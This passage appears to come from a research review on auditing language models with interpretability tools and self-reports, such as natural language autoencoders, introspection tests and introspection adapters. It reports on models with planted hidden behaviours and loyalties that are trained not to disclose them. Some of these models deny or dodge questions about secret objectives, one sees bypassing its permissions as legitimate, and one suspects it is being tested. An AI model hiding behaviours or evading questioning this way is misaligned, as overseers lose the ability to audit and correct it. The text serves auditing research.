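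When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the NLA. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Reading the right documents was more effective than reading activations, but a real model's training data might contain few such documents, or none.

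### Predicting the effect of an edit

A chatbot can often guess why a model behaved strangely, as Opus 4.1 did with the Russian replies. Auditors then have to work out which guess is right. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help with this, using behaviour that nobody had planted.

Researchers gave prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, to several models and collected 30 replies to each. Another model looked for unexpected behaviour in the replies. An agent then investigated the cause by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new replies and counting how often the behaviour still occurred.

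In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that included a function for generating random numbers. The function multiplied a random fraction by a number called "max", rounded down and added a number called "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it would produce whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said they would run from 2 to 9, and it made the same kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the misleading names caused most of the mistakes.

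The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A language model read the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers took true claims from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigating agent had chosen to test them.

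Some of the predicting models could also use an interpretability tool on Gemma's activations up to five times. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims. Each score is the chance that the model rated a random true claim more likely than a random false one.

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
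| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the scores, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The researchers got the same overall result with Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma. Allowing more uses of each tool didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings. All four researchers had worked on at least one of these tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

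The tools improved some predictions and made others worse. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predicting model was assessing the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in ordinary language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma represented MiniLM's inability to write text, so the predicting model correctly became more doubtful of the claim.

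In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but rarely stated the causal link between them. The researchers found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predicting model could already see in the conversation.

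### Why planted secrets are easier to find

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors with models that researchers had deliberately altered. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models with planted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they stand out. If a model is trained to have a secret word, like those of Cywiński and colleagues, the word may show up in its activations even when nobody has mentioned anything related to it. An auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. The words "max" and "min" caused the mistake about the random numbers, but they didn't stand out, because they were in the prompt along with everything else that might have caused it. An auditor needed to know which part of the prompt mattered, and the tools rarely showed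 that.

This may also explain why the NLA was so useful in the Russian case. Frequent references to Russian stand out in an English conversation, much as a secret word would. The faulty translations had also changed the model through a specific set of training examples, which is also how researchers plant secrets on purpose. Tools like these might therefore be good at finding accidents of training that leave something out of place, but much worse at explaining ordinary mistakes.

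The prediction test differs from a real audit in several ways. The behaviours it covered were mostly simple, such as coding errors or odd choices in a short story, and the tools might do better with behaviours such as an attempt to fool a grader. The predicting models could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. People can learn the effect of an edit by trying it, without an interpretability tool, but the test is useful because auditors rely on the same tools for questions they can't answer so easily.

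In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues apply this to claims in Anthropic's system cards, such as the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is a prediction about a different situation. Karvonen and colleagues think activation readings are only suggestive evidence for claims like this. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't say how much an auditor could have learned from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

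### Searching without a strange reply to explain

In one of Anthropic's tests from July 2025, an auditing agent used an interpretability tool, rather than anything the model had done, to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by testing the model. This was close to the kind of discovery auditors hope for, although the agent knew that researchers had tampered with the model and that the model probably had odd habits.

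Auditors can also search broadly without looking inside the model. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with a model at once to search for any worrying behaviour, with no particular one specified in advance. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. During the audit of Claude 4, it also found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards mystical themes. But it produced many suspicious transcripts, and a person had to read them to decide which mattered.

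Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools could help with this kind of search, for instance by scanning many transcripts and flagging those with unusual descriptions. Their prediction test doesn't measure that, because it starts with behaviour somebody has already noticed. A fair trial would apply both methods to the same transcripts, with the same amount of reviewer time, and count the real problems each one found.

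## Can a model tell us what we did not think to ask?

An auditor who has no strange reply to explain could also ask the model itself, "What should I have asked you?" This takes little effort, and the answer might mention a habit or an ability that no tester has thought of. But it is hard to tell whether the answer reflects anything inside the model. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write a convincing description of a state whether or not they are in it.

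A model's report counts as introspection only if it depends on the model's own states, and not just on its text input or general knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude had done an addition in one way but, when asked how, described the method that children learn at school. This report fails the test because it describes how people add rather than what Claude had done.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection. First, the description has to be accurate. Second, it has to depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that says it is a neural network is accurate, but it may say so only because it was trained to. Third, the state has to influence the description internally, not through text the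 model has already written. A model that concludes it is thinking about the sea because its own text keeps mentioning the sea fails this condition, since any reader could conclude the same. Fourth, the model has to represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just saying a word because of it. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

### Comparing a model with a well-informed outsider

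If a model's report about itself is only a good guess, another model with the same information should guess just as well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) based an early test on this idea in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a question might give the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second letter of the model's continuation. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama.

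On tasks that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%). With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models work out internally what they would write and then identify the property they were asked about.

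That explanation also fits the failures. The models couldn't usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, because a review is too long to work out in one step. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. As the researchers point out, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a given situation can try it. The test also supplies the situation, which someone searching for things nobody has thought to ask about doesn't have.

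In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that a model might predict itself well just because it resembles itself. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for an outsider with the same knowledge. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

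Song and colleagues tested this with grammar, where they could measure what a model represents without asking it. Given two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the model's preference is

Δ = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model directly which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's answers should follow its own Δ more closely than they follow its near-twin's.

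Across 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than its similarity to other models would predict. The correlation between answers and preferences was never above 0.25, although the models were good at grammar by both measures. The researchers got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even when it was a random string of words.

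This is a serious problem for the idea that we can learn what a model represents by asking it. These models certainly represent grammar, but their answers about it seem to come from somewhere else. However, this is a null result from models with no training in self-prediction, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they respond, on a set of tasks designed to exclude outside inference, but that success on one task or by one model doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

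### Planting a thought

Researchers can also put a known state into a model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey did this to several Claude models with 50 random words. For "bread", the researcher records the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that somebody might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, the software added *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer.

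Strengthening the direction for a word makes that word more likely, so it would be unremarkable for the model to write "bread" after this. A "yes" is more interesting because the model has to detect that something doesn't fit. A response therefore counted only if the model claimed to notice a thought before it named the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it didn't answer "yes" more often.

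Some failures were odd. When "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected an injection and named the right concept. When the model adds that the thought feels intrusive or overly intense, it may be confabulating.

Macar and colleagues investigated where the ability comes from in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had learned only to continue text, claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time when there was one and 42% of the time when there wasn't. The version trained as a chatbot reported fewer of the injected thoughts but made no false claims. The researchers then compared public copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training and found that the change came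 from preference training, in which a model learns from a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Training on examples of good answers alone didn't have this effect.

They also found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features in its later layers promote the answer "No" by default. An injected thought activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the "No" features. When the researchers restored the "No" features to their normal level, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

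The same training that stops false claims also seems to stop true ones. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the activations at one layer raised detection by about 75 percentage points on words not used in its training, with no false claims. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers, and these faded in the last few. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false claims.

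A chatbot's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report, and its "yes" may not tell us much either. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often notice an injection but name the wrong concept, commonly "apple". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) summarises the argument of some critics that the models have only a general ability to detect anomalies. It replies that noticing an internal change still counts as introspection, provided the model's report depends on that change.

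For finding content nobody asked about, what counts as an anomaly matters more than this dispute. Bread stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation, and a planted secret stands out in much the same way. An association the model picked up in ordinary training presumably wouldn't. An alarm that only signaled that something was odd could still be useful if it showed an inspector where to look, but it probably wouldn't go off for everything the model knows.

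### Reporting habits learned in training

A model's habits last longer than its passing thoughts and are closer to what auditors want to know about. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and then asked them to describe themselves. According to Song and colleagues' summary, models that had learned to write insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure", although this training had shown them only the behaviour. Song and colleagues suggest a less impressive explanation, that the original training text already linked insecure code with people's descriptions of writing it.

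Such reports seem to fail when a habit appears only in special circumstances. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained models on narrow tasks that led to broader bad behaviour. One model learned to add a poisonous ingredient to some fish recipes and then gave dangerous advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea. Another learned to give false answers to trivia questions. The training data didn't teach these models to deny anything, but neither reported its behaviour correctly when the researchers asked general questions about it.

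Even for ordinary behaviour, a model's description of itself may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they did. Direct self-reports barely predicted behaviour, scoring +0.04, and they understated harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general scored +0.16. Making a model choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour scored best, at +0.22, but the paper suggests that most of the useful information was general knowledge about AI assistants, which an auditor could have got from a different model.

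### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might be able to improve these reports with training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what activates a given feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received the feature as if it were a word in its prompt. They trained the models on descriptions from existing interpretability tools.

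In the table, the middle column shows how closely a new description matched the existing one, as scored by another language model. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where those activations would be strong. Both scores go up to 100.

| Explaining model | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (explaining itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
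| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, because Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than a much larger model explained it. But its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained it just as well, which looks more like the similarity effect that Song and colleagues describe. The larger model and Qwen also needed an extra component to convert the activations into a usable format. Without preparatory training for that component, the larger model, which has 70 billion weights, scored only 12.6 on whole activations, so part of its disadvantage probably came from the conversion.

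The result is useful anyway, because it gives a developer who wants an explainer a reason to start from the model itself or a closely related one. But someone still has to choose which feature to explain, and the training teaches the model to produce the kind of description that existing tools give.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closer to asking an open question. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. They trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes any of these versions describe its habit in response to a general question such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?"

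The adapter also worked to some extent on models unlike those it had trained on. The researchers tested it on the 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had released, each with a planted behaviour it had been trained not to confess. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. This is among the strongest results favouring self-report over inspection, though people had planted all of these behaviours.

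The adapter did less well on the Llama model with a hidden goal of scoring highly with reward models. The researchers asked it 100 general questions that mentioned no particular habit. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 biases, up from 2 without it, but it never reported the goal. An auditor would have learned about several strange habits but would still have had to work out what connected them.

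Most of the tests used behaviour that researchers had added to a model after fixing the starting point for the adapter. Another experiment used behaviour that was already present in the starting model, which is more relevant to knowledge and habits that a model has had all along. The share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, and without the adapter it was zero. So the adapter can reveal something that was there from the start, but it seems to be much better at reporting recent changes.

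The adapter also gives false reports. Shenoy and colleagues warn that it tends to report habits from its training even in models that lack them, especially the original model. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it on seven models with planted behaviours and one without. It named one behaviour in response to every prompt but completely missed a very similar one, in which the model was supposed to switch to French after a certain code word. For that model, nearly every answer confidently described some other habit.

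Their alternative trains a separate adapter for each model. They record the model's activations on its own training examples and on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as the direction for whatever the model learned. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Across the eight models, at least one of five answers was right for 66% of the prompts, compared with 39% for the earlier adapter. Answers that described an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29% of all answers.

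Nearly three in ten answers are invented, which would still waste a lot of an auditor's time. The training may encourage invention, because it has the model continue replies that begin "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". But the correct reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. In the French example, the adapter produced almost no correct reports from early copies of the model that hadn't yet acquired the habit, but correct reports for more than half the prompts from later copies that had. Some reports also went beyond the training data. For the model with the poisonous recipes, one report was that it liked "adding a dash of danger" to its replies, which describes its wider behaviour better than any recipe does. However, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the automatic grader had counted as this general.

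### When the model chooses what to mention

No published study seems to have tested models on the exact question "What should I have asked?" In the closest tests, researchers ask the model whether anything is unusual, which is an easier question because the model only has to consider departures from normal.

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injected thoughts. It answered yes in 20% of trials with nothing injected and in 42% of trials with a concept injected. But only 2 of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept. In one, after "amphitheaters" was injected, it described grand concert halls that seemed to echo with its thoughts. In both models that Macar and colleagues tested, a similar open question led to fewer correct detections and more false ones. The models were more reliable when told what might have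 happened and what to look for, but an auditor searching for the unknown can't tell them that.

A model's answer may leave out the most important thing because the model has not connected it with the question. For example, Sonnet 4.5 kept track of line lengths while continuing a passage, but a general question would have given it no particular reason to mention them. Even if a model could report everything it represents, it would have to predict which of millions of items the user would care about. That prediction would depend on what people usually find interesting, so the answer would favour subjects people already ask about.

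A model may also supply an answer because the question seems to imply that there is one. Asking "What did I miss?" suggests that something was missed, and chatbots learn to be helpful. For example, in 20% of trials, Opus 4.1 reported something unusual when nothing was there, but it made no false claims when the prompt explained that some trials would contain no injected thought.

A model may also have learned to keep quiet. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to be more honest about hidden objectives. Under questioning, the trained models revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, whereas the original models revealed none. The questioning began with a multiple-choice question and built on the model's earlier admissions. When the researchers dropped that opening and asked "What is your secret objective?", the models more often denied having one or refused to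 answer. An even vaguer question would be easier for a secretive model to evade, since it could answer honestly about something else.

Kim and colleagues' agentic interpretability, in which a cooperative model decides what to teach the user, can work only if none of these problems is too severe. Researchers could test this directly by planting several facts or habits in a model, having people who don't know about them ask only open questions, and counting the true and false items that come up. They should also ask the same questions of a similar model without the planted items and of an unrelated model that has read a description of the first model. If the unrelated model produces much the same list, the answers come from general knowledge.

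A chatbot's suggestions might still be useful even if they don't come from introspection. Opus 4.1 guessed that faulty translations had caused another model's Russian replies, and it didn't need introspection to do so. An auditor can use such suggestions as they would a knowledgeable colleague's, and check them.

Asking a model a question can also make its activations easier to inspect, even when its answer is worthless. A question about line length made numbers appear in the Jacobian lens, and the Qwen model's middle layers registered an injected concept that the model denied in its answer. An auditor could therefore ask a model an open question, read its activations as it answers, and compare them with the answer. This wouldn't catch everything, since a model can refuse to discuss a secret word without representing that word.

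## How can a finding that nobody predicted be checked?

When Cywiński and colleagues' auditor guessed that a model's secret word was "gold", the researchers could check the guess because they had chosen the word themselves. An inspector who searches a model without a question has no known answer against which to check a finding, such as a tool's report that the beehive network responds to a faint warble in the hum. A broad search also produces many mistakes, so the inspector needs another way to tell them from discoveries.

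### Why a broad search produces false alarms

Suppose an inspector screens 10,000 features, and 20 of them reveal something that matters. The screening tool is fairly good: it flags 80% of the features that matter and only 1% of the others. The results would be

20 × 0.80 = 16 true findings

9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about one in seven flagged features is a real finding, and the tool has missed four other features that matter. If only two of the 10,000 features mattered, the inspector would expect one or two true findings alongside the same 100 false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the more than 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would produce about 300,000 false alarms.

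The inspector will probably look at the most surprising results first. Those results are more likely than others to be mistakes, because a mistake doesn't have to be consistent with how the model works.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running such a check on the 116 flagged features, with the same error rates, would leave about 13 true findings and one false alarm. But if half of the false alarms also pass the second test, about 50 of them remain. This could easily happen if both tests rely on language models' guesses from the same text.

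### What natural language autoencoders make up

Researchers can measure some of the mistakes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in NLA descriptions about the text the model under study was reading, then check them against that text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the descriptions became more informative in other ways.

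Most of the false claims were related to the text. In one case, the NLA generated a claim that a passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. The passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention those annals. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Its claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had appeared in its descriptions of earlier tokens. In practice, the researchers look for themes in the descriptions and take a detail more seriously when it recurs.

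These rules are sensible but limited, because descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The same verbaliser writes them all from similar activations, so anything it tends to mention will also recur. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, for example, found mentions of "book" for models with quite different secrets. An inspector should therefore also count how often the verbaliser mentions the same thing for unrelated texts.

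Trusting themes over details also risks missing the discovery. The theme "diet may affect circulation" would have been of no use to Swanson, whose discovery was about fish oil and one particular disease. The rules also come from claims about the text, which researchers can check. Nobody knows whether the rules work as well for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

It can help to separate reading an activation from drawing conclusions about it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbaliser might report only an award ceremony, or name the wrong host. If it is also answering a question, nobody can tell whether it misread the activation or read it correctly and answered badly.

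Zhao and colleagues train one model to turn an activation back into text without being given a question. A second model then answers questions using only that text, which a person can also read. This method answered questions about the gist of a passage up to 17 percentage points better than the best earlier method, and questions about details up to 9 points better. The text makes the reading easier to check, but the method is designed to recover the original passage, which an inspector usually already has. It therefore reveals little about what the inspected model has added to the passage.

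### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true

An NLA has a built-in test, since its reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is right.

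Suppose a clerk asks a colleague for "the letter from the angry dentist", and the colleague brings the right letter, perhaps because no other letter mentions teeth. The description could still be wrong about the writer, who might be a cheerful vet.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter to a reconstruction. The test takes a description, changes one claim to a false alternative, and measures

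effect of the claim = (score of the original description) − (score of the changed description)

The score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the real one. It is 0 if the match is no better than with an unrelated activation, and 1 if the match is perfect. If a description scores 0.84, and changing a king's name in it lowers the score only to 0.83, the rebuilt activation hardly depends on which king the description names.

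Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. Stricter and looser thresholds gave 1.6% and 4.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because the test isn't very sensitive. But even if it missed three-quarters of the claims that mattered, the 2.1% would rise only to about 8%.

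The main reason seems to be that many of the details aren't in the activation. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. The reconstruction stayed accurate when the description was paraphrased but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on what the description was broadly about. The verbaliser can therefore fill in a king's name with almost no effect on its score.

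Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial tests, where every fact in the text was known. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs of standard training. For example, a verbaliser might falsely write that a buyer paid in silver whenever the buyer was a farmer. The reconstructor would learn that "silver" meant "farmer", so the false statement would still help the reconstruction. When Dingeto used a reconstructor trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

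Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used paraphrases and French translations to look for hidden codes. These are only weak evidence against codes like this one, because a French translation would still include the detail that the buyer paid in silver. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstruction can at least help someone choose between a true description and a false one, using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. Given a real activation, the reconstructor chose the matching description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time.

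That second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. It also comes from a single NLA. The study treated the NLA's original descriptions as true, which they often aren't. When the original claim was false, the judge had no true option to prefer, which would have pulled the result towards 50%. Still, the judge could compare each description with the real activation, which no human inspector could do.

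Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result by deleting claims. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

Developers might be able to improve on this. Denamganaï suggests rewarding an NLA for descriptions that rule out close but false alternatives. Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep certain facts easy for a probe to read, so that the probe can check the verbaliser's descriptions of them. In a model with 160 million weights, an independent probe then scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But somebody has to choose those facts before training, so the training wouldn't cover a fact that nobody thought of.

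### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The information in a true description can also come from the verbaliser, which is itself a language model and may contain information that the model under study lacks. For example, a verbaliser might correctly name the workshop that made the museum's clock even if the museum's model doesn't contain that information.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using two earlier verbalisers, one specially trained and one not. Both had to answer questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the activations of a model that had read the country's name. In the main comparison, the verbaliser and the model under study were versions of the same language model. As a baseline, the researchers gave that language model the original text and the question, but no activations.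 The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

| Language model | Trained verbaliser | Untrained verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbaliser did better than a model that only read the text. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a tool has read anything from a model's internal states beyond the model's input, although earlier studies had used such scores as evidence for verbalisers.

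To check whether the activations contained enough information to recover the input, the researchers then trained another model to turn Llama's activations back into text, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from that text. That copy got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the trained verbaliser. It did about as well or better on three other kinds of question, but worse on two kinds about athletes. A verbaliser could therefore get most of its score by working out what the input said and answering from its own knowledge.

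Li and colleagues also paired verbalisers with models whose knowledge differed from theirs. When the verbaliser knew something the model under study did not, the verbaliser's answers often reflected its own knowledge.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a particular model knows. The study didn't test NLAs, but an NLA's verbaliser is also a language model with its own knowledge.

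One check is to test the verbaliser on invented facts that only the model under study has learned, such as the biographies Karvonen and colleagues made up. Another is to have a second language model describe the same text without access to any activations, then discard whatever its description shares with the verbaliser's. The remaining claims might include information from inside the model, but they will also include anything the verbaliser made up, so this comparison can remove uninteresting findings but can't confirm that the rest are true.

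### What a tool finds in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. Part of the fish's brain seemed to respond. The scanner had measured thousands of small regions, and some will look active by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several common tools produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

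A language model with random weights has had no training, so it can't have learned anything. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still found features in such models, and that an automatic scoring method rated these features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

These features can reflect real properties of the input. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so an SAE might well find a feature for texts that mention Tuesday, but this wouldn't show that the network had learned about Tuesdays. A researcher can guard against that mistake by running the whole search on a random network as well. If the search produces 100 interesting features in the trained network and 90 in the random one, few of the 100 are good evidence of anything learned.

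If a model may have learned something late in training, a copy from before that stage makes a better comparison. Park and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and their interventions failed to make earlier copies draw small blue circles. But passing either test shows only that training made a difference, and the researcher could still have described the result wrongly.

### Checks that don't rely on the tool

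Researchers can check a finding by changing the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as an example of a good check. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas seemed to be active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the Texas feature, the model would probably have given some other answer.

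Even this check has a weakness, because the features came from a substitute model that may work differently inside. Researchers had trained the substitute to imitate the real model while being easier to read. But the answer came from the real model, so predictions based on a badly wrong substitute would probably have failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar check on an NLA. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activation. The model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

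The intervention worked only about half the time and produced some odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The intervention may also just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoided this problem, because the researchers' only edit to the description was to turn a reward into a penalty. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the model's choice, but point out that the activation could represent a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The edit would have much the same effect in each case.

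If an intervention has no effect, the model may still represent the content. It may not use that content for the task being tested, or the researchers may have changed the wrong layer.

A finding is more believable if it correctly predicts what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if an inspector thinks the insurer's model can recognise letters written by relatives, the relevant activations should also separate relatives' letters from others in a new set whose authors the insurer knows. The two groups of letters should be as similar as possible in other ways. If relatives tend to write longer letters, a feature for length would also pass the test.

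Šekrst and Geld make this objection to the evidence that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. More realistic prompts led the NLA to mention tests less often, but the same would happen if the activations only recorded how artificial a prompt looked. A good prediction must not also follow from the main alternative explanations. It should also beat predictions made from the transcript alone, which none of the tools did in the August 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

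One way to check a finding is to use a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features. But the descriptions often made more specific claims than any SAE feature, so the agreement was mostly about broad subjects. For example, if both methods find "Korean history", that doesn't confirm what the description says about a particular king.

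Two tools can also share a mistake, because both may read the same activation and use a language model to put the result into words. Different tools, and even different versions of the same tool, don't always agree. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection.

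Researchers can check a finding by looking for its source in the training data. In the case of the Russian replies, the faulty translations were the best evidence because they existed whether or not the NLA was right. But a very large body of text contains something to support almost any theory, so a matching document is much more convincing when researchers have used the theory to predict what kind of document they will find and where.

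Failing to find a source is weak evidence against a theory. No single document told GPT-3.5 that City 50337 was Paris, for example.

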